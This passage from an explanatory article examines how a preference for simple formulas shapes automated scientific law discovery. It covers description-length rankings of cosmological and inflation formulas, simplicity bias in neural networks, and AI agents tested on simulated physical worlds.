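- The third covers whole numbers c_j that appear when the program tidies a formula, such as the 2 in 2x when it replaces x + x.
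- The last is the cost of the adjustable parameters. The sender states each value θ_i in steps of size Δ_i, about 3.5 times its statistical uncertainty, and the factor of 2 covers the sign. A parameter that the data pin down tightly needs more digits and costs more.

Desmond shows that this is nearly the same as a Bayesian comparison. The last term acts as an Occam factor. The second term amounts to a simplicity prior in which a formula's probability is proportional to n⁻ᵏ, much like Solomonoff's 2⁻ᴷ. A lead of one nat multiplies a formula's odds by e, or about 2.7.

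### The accepted law of expansion comes 39th

The *Friedmann equation*, which follows from general relativity, gives the rate H at which the universe was expanding at different times. In its simplest form it is

$$H^2 = \theta_0 + \theta_1 x^3$$

where x is the factor by which the wavelength of light has stretched since it set out, θ₀ represents dark energy and θ₁ represents matter. Bartlett and colleagues ran their search on 32 measurements based on the ages of galaxies, and separately on 1,590 supernovae. The table compares the winner for each set of data with the Friedmann equation, in nats.

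| Data | Formula for H² | Corrections | Structure | Parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy ages | θ₀x² | 8.36 | 5.49 | 2.53 | 16.39 |
| Galaxy ages | θ₀ + θ₁x³ | 7.28 | 12.48 | 3.76 | 23.51 |
| Supernovae | θ₀xˣ | 706.18 | 6.93 | 5.11 | 718.22 |
| Supernovae | θ₀ + θ₁x³ | 701.85 | 12.48 | 8.81 | 723.13 |

The Friedmann equation scores 7.12 nats worse than the top-ranked formula on the galaxy ages and 4.91 nats worse on the supernovae, which correspond to odds of about 1,240 to 1 and 136 to 1 against it. Thirty-eight formulas rank above it for the galaxies and 36 for the supernovae.

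Most of the strength of these odds doesn't come from the data. The Friedmann equation fits both data sets better than the top-ranked formula does. For the galaxies, its better fit favours it by about 3 to 1, but the prior on structure favours θ₀x² by about 1,100 to 1 and the parameters favour θ₀x² by another 3 to 1. For the supernovae, the fit favours the Friedmann equation by 76 to 1, but the penalties for its extra symbols and second parameter outweigh this. Akaike's criterion, which penalises the extra parameter by 1 and doesn't penalise symbols, would put the Friedmann equation ahead of θ₀xˣ by more than 3. But another two-parameter formula, in which H² grows exponentially with x, fits the supernovae equally well, so the criterion would not single out the Friedmann equation.

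The formula θ₀xˣ does so well because it happens to resemble the accepted law over the range of most of the data. If matter makes up a third of the critical density, and z stands for x − 1, the two formulas are proportional to

$$1 + z + z^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}z^3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 + z + z^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}z^3 + \dots$$

They differ by less than 3% at z = 0.5, but by almost a factor of three at z = 2. For the microwave background, x is about 1,090 and xˣ has more than 3,000 digits, so the winning formula fails as a law for the whole history of the universe.

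Bartlett and colleagues call their top-ranked equations the most economical descriptions of these data, but not necessarily the true history of the universe's expansion. Desmond says it would be premature to rule out the Friedmann equation.

### Why brevity wins when data are weak

The penalty for a longer formula stays the same however many measurements there are, while the benefit of a better fit grows roughly in proportion to their number. A longer, more accurate formula therefore ranks above a shorter one only when there is enough data.

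The galaxy ages show how much data this can take. The Friedmann equation takes about 8.2 nats more to state than θ₀x², but it fit the 32 measurements only 1.1 nats better. If that advantage grew in proportion to the data, the two formulas would score equally after about 275 measurements, allowing for the slow increase in the nats needed to state the Friedmann equation's extra parameter. Beating every other short formula would take more data, because some of them follow the Friedmann curve more closely than θ₀x² does.

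Bartlett and colleagues measured this by simulating galaxy ages in a universe that obeys the Friedmann equation. With errors of 20%, about the size of the real ones, the search needed roughly 1,000 measurements to rank the true law first. It needed a few hundred with errors of 10%, and ten with errors of 5%. So the result from 32 real measurements is what one should expect if the Friedmann equation is true.

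This is a reasonable way to avoid overfitting, but it makes the ranking a poor test of whether nature is simple, because short formulas will rank highest either way when data are weak.

The same thing happened with the rotation of galaxies. Under modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND), very low observed accelerations should be proportional to the square root of the acceleration due to visible matter. A search for formulas linking the two found many that scored better than the usual versions of MOND, but hardly any of them had this property. In most, the observed acceleration levelled off at a constant value instead. When Desmond weighted all the formulas by their scores, the probability that the acceleration levels off was close to 1.

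This result is not reliable evidence against MOND. Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, also ran the method on simulated galaxies that obey MOND exactly. It failed to find the formula that had generated the data, and it again gave a probability near 1 to the constant value, which was wrong. The real measurements cover too narrow a range of accelerations, with errors too large, to show what happens at the lowest ones. Desmond and his colleagues concluded that these data can neither establish a law of this kind nor rule one out.

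### A tower of exponentials

Data on inflation are weaker still. Theorists have proposed dozens of formulas for the potential V, the energy of the field φ that drove the expansion, but they can test them against only three numbers: the size and spectral index of the early density variations, and an upper limit on gravitational waves from that time. Sousa, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal inflationary potentials*, searched all the short formulas built from two different sets of symbols. The same one won both times:

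$$V = e^{-e^{e^{e^{\varphi}}}}$$

This potential fits the data well and has no adjustable parameters, although that depends on the unit of energy, since a different unit would put a number in front. It is unlike anything a theorist has proposed. It scores well because it has six symbols of only three kinds (φ, the exponential and the inverse), so its structure takes just 6 log 3, or 6.6 nats, to encode. The well-known Starobinsky model, A(1 − e^(−√(2/3) φ))², ranked 1,272nd with one of the sets, mainly because of its length. Two other familiar potentials, proportional to φ² and φ⁴, ranked in the thousands because they fit badly.

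The ranking also depends on the vocabulary. The function tanh φ has two symbols if tanh is one of the basic functions, but 13 if the program has to build it from exponentials and arithmetic. Physicists name the functions they use often, so familiar formulas are short partly because of those names.

### A prior learned from published formulas

Few physicists would expect a formula with four nested exponentials to be correct, however short it was. The score can't reflect that judgement because it counts symbols and ignores their arrangement. By its count, sin x₁ + sin x₂ and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) are equally simple, although sums of sines are common in physics and a sine of a sine is very rare.

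Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, therefore replaced the term k log n with one based on a prior learned from existing formulas. They used the *Katz back-off model*, an old method for predicting the next word in a sentence. Applied to formulas, it estimates how probable each symbol is, given the symbols it sits inside. Suppose the training formulas contain 50 exponentials, and 30 of them act directly on a product. The model then gives a product inside an exponential a probability of about 30/50, slightly reduced to leave room for combinations that don't appear in the training formulas. If no exponential in the collection acts on another exponential, the model "backs off" to a shorter pattern, here the overall frequency of exponentials, and scales it down, so a nested exponential gets a small but nonzero probability. Multiplying the probabilities of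 all the symbols gives the formula's prior, Π, and −log Π replaces k log n.

For the supernovae, they trained the model on 161 equations from physics textbooks and Wikipedia. The Friedmann equation was not among them, but it rose from a rank in the thirties to fourth place, and formulas containing xˣ disappeared from the top four. For inflation, Sousa and colleagues trained the model on several dozen published potentials. With one set of symbols, the top-ranked potential became θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²), which was not in the training collection but closely resembles potentials from early supersymmetric theories. It would need further terms to be stable, because its energy has no lower limit. With the other set, the top-ranked potential was θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ), which still resembles no published potential.

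The learned prior does not always help. In tests on artificial data, plain description length identified √x every time, while the learned prior often ranked it third, probably because general powers are more common than square roots in the training equations. The learned prior did better on 213.81(1 − e^(−0.547x)), a type of curve common in science, which it identified with less data. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, notes that these tests ranked only formulas from a limited list, and calls for more experiments. Other papers have nevertheless begun to use the method, including *Symbolically regressing dark matter halo profiles using weak lensing* (2026).

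This prior is a mechanical version of McAllister's aesthetic induction, since it turns the features of past formulas into a preference about new ones. For the supernovae, it was trained mostly on equations that had already proved successful. For inflation, it was trained on proposed potentials, and observations have not yet shown which of them is right. That version of the prior therefore captures what theorists find plausible, which may or may not resemble what happened in the early universe.

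### Short formulas outside the range of the data

With enough data, a long formula can easily outscore short ones. Ford, Desmond and colleagues (2026), in *The functional form of galaxy and halo luminosity and mass functions*, looked for formulas that give the number of galaxies with a given mass of stars. A published formula with seven parameters and 23 symbols scored about 200 nats better than any formula with ten symbols or fewer, despite the penalty for its length. For the number of galaxies with a given brightness, the best short formulas scored about 30 nats better than the published one. Nobody expected a basic law in either case, because these numbers result from billions of years of complicated events.

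These examples give little support to the common claim that short formulas behave more sensibly than long ones outside the range of the data. For small galaxies, the best short formulas all level off at a constant number. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the preference for simplicity, not to the measurements, and deeper surveys have found that the number keeps rising. The formula θ₀xˣ is also badly wrong beyond the range of the supernovae it summarises.

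The Friedmann equation does much better at great distances, mainly because of the theory behind it rather than its length. Alexander Friedmann derived it in 1922 from general relativity, assuming that matter fills space evenly. General relativity also accounts for Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight. To get xˣ instead, a physicist would have to add some form of energy to the theory whose density changes in just the right way, and describing that energy would probably take more than the 5.5 nats that the shorter formula saves.

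A formula that is the shortest description of one set of data may make the description of all the data longer. Einstein's kind of simplicity concerned a theory's basic ideas, not the length of each formula derived from them. Description length could in principle measure this kind of simplicity too, if someone wrote out a whole theory together with all the evidence for it. That description would be too long to find by exhaustive search, and its length would still depend on the choice of language.

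## Experiments on neural networks and AI agents that look for laws

Programs that search for formulas favor short ones because their programmers included a penalty for length. Many neural networks have no such penalty, yet they often behave as if they did. A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network gives the right outputs for a set of examples. Modern networks often have more weights than examples, so they ought to overfit badly, but they often predict well.

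### A preference that exists before training

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) measured which functions a network favours before it has learned anything. The task was small enough to describe completely. The network received seven zeros or ones and answered with a single zero or one. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ such lists, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

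They set the network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded the list of answers it gave each time. They measured each list's complexity, K, with a method based on data compression. A list of 128 zeros compresses to almost nothing, while the results of 128 coin tosses hardly compress at all. The probability of a list fell roughly in proportion to 2⁻ᴷ as its complexity rose. This is close to Solomonoff's prior, although nobody had designed the network to follow it.

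Even so, a network with random weights doesn't usually compute a simple function. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ, which cancels the fall in each function's probability, so all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely instead, we would almost certainly get a very complex one.

To test whether this bias helps networks predict well, Mingard and colleagues weakened it. They drew the initial weights from a wider bell curve, which makes complex functions more likely in networks built from one common type of unit. They trained a strongly biased network and a weakly biased one on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made any mistakes, then tested both on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training examples perfectly, so fit alone couldn't determine the outputs for the rest.

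When the target function was simple, the weakly biased network made many more errors than the strongly biased one. It tended to learn functions more complex than the target, whereas the strongly biased network usually learned simpler ones. Both did poorly on very complex targets. Choosing at random among all the functions that fit the examples did no better than guessing.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the "weak" bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This bias was still too weak because complex functions so greatly outnumber simple ones.

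They also tried forbidding functions above a certain complexity. Predictions were best when the limit equalled the complexity of the target. A lower limit usually prevented the networks from fitting the examples. A higher limit worsened the weakly biased network's predictions but hardly affected those of the strongly biased network, which rarely produced the more complex functions that the limit allowed.

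In Bayesian terms, this is an unusually clean test of a simplicity prior. Functions that match all the examples have a likelihood of 1 and all others have a likelihood of 0, so only the prior can distinguish between those that match. The prior helped when the target was simple. Averaged over all 2¹²⁸ possible targets, the two networks and the random method would do equally badly, an instance of a no-free-lunch theorem. Mingard and colleagues therefore attribute the success of neural networks to their bias combined with structure in real data.

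### The missing theorem

In August 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* argued that explanations of this kind have a gap, where the name "simplicity" now "does the work a theorem used to do". The guarantees of learning theory apply to whole classes of rules with a low VC dimension. In the newer explanations, an individual function counts as simple because its weights are small or its description is short, but no theorem shows that such a function will predict well.

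Mingard and colleagues do cite a theorem that comes close. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights gives the right answers for all m training examples. The error rate on new examples is then, with high probability, at most about

$$\frac{\ln(1/P)}{m}$$

With 64 examples and a P of 2⁻²⁰, the limit is about 22%. If all functions were equally probable, P would be 2⁻⁶⁴ and the limit would be 69%, which is useless because guessing gives an error of 50%.

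Complexity doesn't appear in this formula. A network biased towards complicated functions would have the same guarantee if it gave enough probability to the right ones. So the theorem is a reason to prefer a prior that suits the data, and someone still has to show that a simplicity prior does. The experiment can't show this in general, because the experimenters chose the targets.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

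Planetary motion suits such experiments because physicists know both a good description of the orbits, Kepler's, and the deeper law that explains it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict a simulated planet's next position from its earlier ones. Its predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen in training.

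To check whether the trained network had also learned Newton's mechanics, Vafa and colleagues gave it small amounts of data for new tasks and examined how it extrapolated. In one task, it had to predict the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A network that already represented distances and masses should have been able to learn this from a few examples, but the forces this one predicted were badly wrong. They then used symbolic regression to find a formula that described those forces. The formula looked nothing like Newton's law and changed with the sample of solar systems.

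They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on records of games tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, even when the pieces on the board were different. This grouping was enough to predict a legal move, which was all their training required.

The network could predict the orbits in its training data without going further than Kepler's laws, because the simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another and each planet moved around its sun in an exact ellipse. Newton's law improved on Kepler's by explaining small departures from the ellipses and the fall of objects on Earth, and the training data included neither. The experiment therefore shows that accurate prediction doesn't automatically lead to unification, but it leaves open whether a transformer would find Newton's law if predicting the data required it.

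### Ellipses from long memory, forces from short memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed three things about the network, the first two of which concerned how it represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own label. At the start of training, the labels for neighbouring intervals were no more related than any others, so the network had to learn from data which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. Points on a circular orbit appeared in its internal representation as a blurred cloud, which made it hard to calculate distances, and therefore forces.

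More data would have helped, but the amount needed rises quickly with the number of labels. In smaller experiments on a simple wave, the error in the network's map of space grew as the number of labels to the power 1.33 and shrank as the amount of data to the power 1.15. Doubling the number of labels therefore required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the network ordinary numbers instead of labels. Small errors then built up from one prediction to the next, but adding noise to the positions during training reduced this buildup.

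The third change was to the network's *context length*, the number of past positions it could use. With a long context, the network fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With a short one, it developed internal quantities that resembled gravitational forces.

A short calculation shows why the length matters. In Newton's mechanics, force determines acceleration, which is the rate at which velocity changes. If **r** is the planet's position, **a** its acceleration and Δt a short time, then

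$$\mathbf r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\mathbf r(t) - \mathbf r(t-\Delta t) + \mathbf a(t)\,\Delta t^2$$

Suppose a planet moves in a circular orbit of radius 1, in units that make its speed 1 as well, and Δt is 0.2. The planet is now at (1, 0), and one step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). Without gravity, its next position would be (1.020, 0.199). Gravity gives it an acceleration of (−1, 0). Multiplying this by Δt² = 0.04 and adding the result changes the prediction to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to about one part in 10,000.

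Two positions and a force are therefore enough to predict the next position. Drawing the orbit by geometry alone takes at least three positions, which are needed to fix the size, shape and orientation of an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Shortening the context to two positions thus prevents a model from fitting the ellipse but still lets it calculate with forces.

The result relied on the assumption that a planet's next position depends only on its last few, which Liu and colleagues call *temporal locality*. This assumption works because of a fact about physics, namely that Newton's law is a second-order differential equation. A short memory could be considered a kind of simplicity, since it gives the network fewer rules to choose from, but that doesn't explain why it works. A network that used only the latest position would have fewer rules still, and it would fail because a single position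 doesn't reveal which way a planet is moving or how fast.

The same assumption would be harmful if something important were unobserved. Le Verrier located Neptune from irregularities that had developed over decades in the motion of Uranus, and a network given only a few successive positions of Uranus could not have done so. This supports Norton's view that successful appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts. Here the researchers knew the relevant fact in advance, because they knew which law they wanted the network to find.

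### Twenty-two invented worlds

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running a program or an experiment, and use the results to decide what to do next. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models as agents in 22 simulated worlds with unusual laws. In one, the force between particles alternates between attraction and repulsion. In another, a steady force pushes everything in one direction, as if space contained a moving ether.

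The agent chooses where to place particles, how fast they start and when to measure them. The simulator returns their positions with about 5% noise. After at most 16 rounds, the agent must submit a program with up to five adjustable parameters that predicts the particles' motion, and a short explanation of the law. To pass, the program's squared error must be less than 10% of the natural variation in the particles' positions. Another language model must also give the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1, using criteria written by people.

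| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed within five attempts | Average explanation score | Typical squared error, as a share of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 50% | 0.61 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 36% | 0.59 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5 (best open model) | 5% | 9% | 0.33 | 10% |

These scores date from May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

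In one world, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly found an attraction that falls off as 1/r and a repulsion that grows in proportion to r, much like that of a cosmological constant. It also worked out that only one of the 26 particles produced the force.

GPT-5.5 predicted motion more accurately than Opus 4.7 but had a slightly lower explanation score. Its explanations hardly improved after four rounds, while those of Opus 4.7 kept improving up to 16. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then refine the law's parameters.

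The strongest models consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension of space. In a world with 20 visible particles and 10 invisible ones, neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 suggested in any run that invisible particles might exist. Opus 4.7 exaggerated the pull of the visible particles to make up for the missing pull. In one run it measured an acceleration near some of the particles that was 6.7 times what the visible ones could produce, and dismissed this as noise and chaotic motion. GPT-5.5 tried other laws, including one with an extra pull towards the centre and an adjustable exponent.

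Astronomers had the same choice with Uranus and Mercury. The agents chose to change the law, which was more parsimonious because it required no new particles, but it was wrong. Their laws weren't always simple in other ways. GPT-5.5's law used all five of the adjustable parameters it was allowed, so a general preference for simplicity doesn't explain its answer.

That explanation fits another world better. This world has three kinds of source, with strengths of +1, +3 and −2, where a negative source repels. In all ten attempts, the two models gave every source the same strength. In two of these, Opus 4.7 found evidence that the strengths differed but dismissed it as overfitting. Caution about complexity is usually sensible with noisy data, but here it led the model to reject a correct result.

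### Too few experiments, or the wrong hypotheses?

Wiemann and colleagues blame the failures mainly on too little experimentation. They compare two attempts by Opus 4.7 in the world where the force alternates between attraction and repulsion. In the successful attempt, it followed the particles for a long time, noticed that their velocities rose and fell, and concluded that the force changed with time. In the other, it guessed from early measurements that the force was a constant attraction falling off as 1/r. The extra data it then collected agreed with this guess, but could hardly have contradicted it, because they covered shorter and shorter times, too short for the force to reverse.

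A more detailed count in the same paper suggests a different main cause. It covers the 50 runs in which the two strongest models failed to predict the motion accurately in the 11 public worlds.

| Main cause of failure | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Program mishandled close encounters between particles | 2 | 8 |
| Experiments couldn't distinguish rival laws | 8 | 1 |
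| Program didn't match the agent's own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Mistook a real effect for noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored warning signs when fitting parameters | 2 | 2 |
| Stopped experimenting too early | 3 | 0 |

Poor experiments and stopping early account for 12 failures, compared with 15 in which the agent didn't consider the right kind of law. The counts are rough, because Opus 4.7 classified the runs and had to choose a single cause for each. Better experiments can help an agent decide between hypotheses it has thought of. But an agent that never considers invisible particles is in effect giving them a prior of zero, which no amount of data can raise.

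The explanation scores aren't perfect either. In one world, the force comes from a "fractional" version of the usual field equation. Qwen3.5 proposed an ordinary inverse-square force with a coefficient of about 0.16, and its predictions were almost exact. It got only 5 out of 10 for its explanation because it hadn't identified the fractional equation. But in two dimensions, one such equation gives exactly an inverse-square force, with a coefficient of 1/(2π), or about 0.159. So Qwen3.5 had probably found the right force law and lost marks for describing it in a more elementary way than the designers did.

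### Laws with something added

Huang, Liu and colleagues introduced a larger test, SciLaws-Bench, in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (September 2026). It has 118 problems from current research in six areas of science. They tested 14 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, at medium reasoning effort.

Half of the test uses real data. The agent has to find a formula that predicts measurements it hasn't seen, and it scores 50% for equalling the best published formula. GPT-6 averaged 51%, the highest of any model. A separate score measures whether a formula makes scientific sense, for example by staying positive when the quantity can't be negative. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in accuracy, the more accurate one also scored higher on scientific sense only about 54% of the time, counting ties as half. In a problem about gold nuclei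 absorbing neutrons, Qwen3.7-Max's formula fit the data best of all but included a resonance that doesn't exist.

A problem about the proton shows how little data may constrain predictions outside their range. The agents had measurements up to a certain energy and had to predict them up to about three times that energy. GPT-5.4-mini tried several formulas, some of which fitted the measurements almost equally well. At the highest energy, their predictions ranged from 0.09 to 1.02. It submitted a smoothly declining formula with four fitted constants, which came third among the 14 models but was less accurate than a published formula with eight constants.

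In the other half of the test, the agent investigates a simulated world governed by a hidden law, which is a published formula that Huang and colleagues have modified, usually by adding something. For example, they took a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake and added a term for the energy that the waves lose as they travel. The agent starts with no data and must choose what to measure. A submission gets half marks for the published formula and full marks only for the whole hidden law.

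GPT-6 recovered the whole law in 42% of the problems, while the average for all 14 models was 12–13%. GPT-6's overall score, which includes partial marks, was 72%, compared with 58% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%, up from 50% for Opus 4.8. Models are therefore improving quickly at this task, although their scores for predicting real data changed less.

### Simple or familiar?

One of the problems involves the Beer–Lambert law, which says that the amount of light a solution absorbs is proportional to its concentration and to the distance the light travels through it. All 14 models found this law in the simulated world, but none found everything that had been added to it. They might have preferred the shorter formula, or stopped looking once they recognised a law from their training.

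Huang and colleagues tested the models' memory by describing each problem without any data and asking for the standard formula. All 14 models could produce the published formula for 11 of the 118 problems, including the Beer–Lambert law, and none could produce it for 46 others. In the simulated worlds, the models recovered the published part of the law 92% of the time for the 11 formulas they all remembered and 61% for the 46 that none remembered. They recovered the whole hidden law at an equally low rate in both groups.

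This suggests that familiarity matters, but it doesn't rule out a preference for simplicity. Well-known formulas are often short, which could also make them easier to find. Because the hidden law usually adds something to the published one, the familiar answer is usually also the simpler one. Noise may contribute too. Huang and colleagues set the noise so that the hidden law accounts for at least about 90% of the variation in the simulated measurements. If an added term has a smaller effect than the noise, an agent with few measurements might reasonably leave it out. Similarly, a search that penalises length ranks the Friedmann equation 39th when data are scarce.

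A problem about carbon dioxide in the atmosphere separates the two explanations better. The hidden law was a constant plus an exponential. GPT-5.5 tried that form and then submitted a quadratic. Both have three adjustable parameters, so the number of parameters gave it no reason to prefer the quadratic. The two curves are similar over the 68 years that the measurements could cover, but they differ further back. GPT-5.5's formula implies that the air contained about 397 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 1850, when the true figure was about 285.

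Given the real measurements of carbon dioxide, GPT-5.5 submitted a much longer formula, a cubic with three seasonal waves, and beat a published formula with 12 constants. So it doesn't always choose short formulas. It may simply have been defaulting to polynomials, though one problem isn't enough to show this.

A better test would change a familiar law without making it longer. *NewtonBench* (2025) contains such problems, including a version of gravity that weakens with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. Wiemann and colleagues report that leading models solved only about 30% of its complex problems, and that a little noise halved their performance. Showing that familiarity was responsible, however, would require comparing these results with results for the unaltered laws at the same difficulty. In *PhysGym*, Chen, Piȩkos and colleagues (2025) instead control how much background knowledge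 the agent gets about each problem. Comparing results on the same problem with and without that background could show how much an agent relies on what it already knows.

Neither DiscoverPhysics nor SciLaws-Bench can show whether a preference for simple laws leads to the truth about nature. The worlds in DiscoverPhysics follow laws that people invented and could describe in a line or two. For SciLaws-Bench, AI agents proposed several modified versions of each published formula, and a judge chose the hidden law partly for its simplicity. The part of the test that uses real data also rejects formulas with too many fitted constants. An agent with a strong simplicity prior could therefore do well on these tests even if most undiscovered laws were complicated. To test the prior, the designers would need to include simple and complicated laws in the proportions found in nature, which nobody knows.

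## Building a preference for simplicity into AI systems that do science

Designers of programs that search for laws have built in a preference for simplicity in at least four ways. These methods use different senses of "simple" and go wrong in different circumstances.

### Trading length against accuracy

PySR, a widely used program for symbolic regression, keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity. As Cranmer (2023) explains in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, complexity normally means the number of symbols, but users can choose another measure. For example, a dilogarithm is common in particle physics but unusual in the study of fluids, so how much it adds to a formula's complexity should depend on the field.

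*Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes one of PySR's rules for choosing a formula from the list. The rule discards every formula whose error is more than 1.5 times the smallest on the list. From the rest, it picks the formula with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per added symbol, compared with the next shorter formula on the list. Suppose the errors are 8 for a formula with three symbols, 1.2 for one with five and 1.0 for one with nine. The three-symbol formula is discarded because its error exceeds the cut-off of 1.5. The five-symbol formula scores log(8/1.2)/2 = 0.95 and the nine-symbol formula log(1.2/1.0)/4 = 0.05, so the rule picks the five-symbol formula. If the nine-symbol formula had an error of 0.7 instead, the cut-off would fall to 1.05 and only that formula would remain. The rule therefore favours syntactic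 simplicity, but it can choose a long formula if the data are accurate enough.

The rule can also choose formulas that are too long. In *Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) gave PySR data consisting of a constant, 31, plus noise. With its default settings, PySR never returned a constant, whatever the noise level or the number of points. A constant can't score well because there is no shorter formula for it to improve on.

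PySR can use only the variables it receives. If something unmeasured affects the data, the program will look for a formula that imitates the effect using the measured variables, as the AI agents did in the simulated world with invisible particles.

### Choosing a few terms from a library

*Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) introduced SINDy, a program that looks for equations describing how a system changes over time. The user supplies a library of candidate terms, such as x, x² and sin x, and the program writes the rate of change of x as a weighted sum of them. Brunton and colleagues assume only that few of these terms matter. The program fits all the weights, sets those below a threshold to zero, refits the rest and repeats until the list of terms stops changing.

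SINDy's preference for few terms also favours few adjustable parameters, since each term has one. But a complicated function counts as one term, just as a simple one does, if it is in the library. For example, a pendulum's acceleration is proportional to the sine of its angle. The law has one term if the library includes sines, but needs infinitely many if it includes only powers of the angle. *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Rapid Model Recovery* (2018) warns that SINDy can also pick the wrong terms when the candidates overlap.

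A small weight doesn't always mean a small effect. Suppose a body slows down according to

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2v - 0.05\,v^3$$

and the threshold is 0.1. The program will delete the cubic term, although at a speed of 10 it contributes 50 and the other term only 20. If the user measures speed in units ten times as large, the cubic weight becomes 5 and the term survives. Brunton and colleagues recommend testing the result on data kept out of the fit, which would expose this mistake.

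Unobserved variables cause a different problem. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, a standard model of the prey is dx/dt = αx − βxy. Someone who counts only the prey will find that a population of the same size sometimes grows and sometimes shrinks, so no fixed formula in x alone can predict its growth. *Deep Generative Modeling for Identification of Noisy, Non-Stationary Dynamical Systems* (2024) instead lets the coefficients vary with time. The law becomes dx/dt = a(t)x, where a(t) = α − βy, so changes in a(t) reflect changes in the number of predators. This method recovered the predators' behaviour accurately from noiseless data, though noise made it harder. Le Verrier inferred Neptune in much the same way, from a changing error in the predicted position of Uranus.

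Even a successful reconstruction can't determine the number of predators from the prey alone, because doubling that number and halving β gives exactly the same prey. *A joint optimization approach to identifying sparse dynamics* (2025) describes the same problem in another system, where infinitely many equations with equally few terms reproduce everything observable. *Discovering Sparse Interpretable Dynamics from Partial Observations* (2021) adds that a hidden quantity with little effect on the visible ones may be impossible for any method to reconstruct.

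### Learning the prior from known formulas

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo prefer to give every formula a probability. Their prior depends on how often each operation, such as addition or a logarithm, appears in a collection of existing formulas. Their program then looks for the formula with the lowest value of

$$-\log L_{\max} + \frac{k+1}{2}\log N - \log p$$

where L_max is again the best-fit likelihood, k the number of adjustable parameters, N the number of measurements and p the formula's prior. The middle term is an approximate Occam factor, and the extra 1 in it is for the unknown noise level. Like the other scores based on description length, this one needs no separate rule for choosing from a list.

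On the data where PySR failed, the program always found the constant. When the true law was a straight line and the noise was high, it sometimes chose a law that was too simple, but its predictions were almost as good as the true law's. PySR overfitted badly in those cases.

This prior favors familiar expressions as well as short ones. A long or unusual law needs more data to be accepted, but enough data will outweigh the prior. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo also show that no method can do better on average if the true laws are distributed as the prior assumes, but nobody knows whether they are. The method estimates the noise level from the data, so it can mistake the effect of something unobserved for measurement error.

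### Units, symmetries and limits

Designers can also rule out formulas that break known principles. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) lists consistent units, symmetries, conservation laws and correct behaviour in limiting cases. For example, if the time of a pendulum's small swings depends only on its length ℓ, its mass and the strength of gravity g, it must be proportional to √(ℓ/g), because no other combination has units of time. Designers can therefore exclude formulas that include the mass without taking any measurements.

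These constraints encode symmetry and agreement with established theory. They don't penalize a law for being long, but they exclude any law that breaks them, however much data supports it. A program that required mirror symmetry in 1956 could never have found the law of beta decay, and one that required Newton's law wherever gravity is weak could never propose MOND. A constraint can also reveal something unseen. If no formula for the visible particles conserves energy, something else may be carrying the energy away, as Pauli guessed.

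Constraints can be less rigid, since a strict filter can discard bad formulas that would have led the search to a good one. In *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) let their program break the rules early in a search, then gradually tightened them. They tested it on bacterial growth, with rules about how temperature and acidity affect that growth. When they discarded every rule-breaking formula from the start, the error outside the range of the training data was almost 190 times as large.

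### How much data overrules a prior

Suppose a program penalizes a formula by log 5 nats per symbol, as description length does with five kinds of symbol. Two extra symbols add 2 log 5 = log 25, or about 3.2 nats, to the penalty, so the longer formula starts with odds of 25 to 1 against it relative to the shorter one.

Consider again the spring whose stretch is either proportional to the load or includes a small extra term. Suppose the longer law is true, it has two more symbols, and neither law has adjustable parameters. At the load in use, their predictions differ by Δ = 1 millimetre. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, each measurement favours the true law by an average of

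$$\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\ \text{nats}$$

With σ = 2 millimetres, this is 1/8 of a nat, so it takes about 26 measurements to cancel the prior.

| Typical error of one measurement | Measurements needed for even odds | Measurements needed for 100 to 1 in favour of the longer law |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 104 | 251 |
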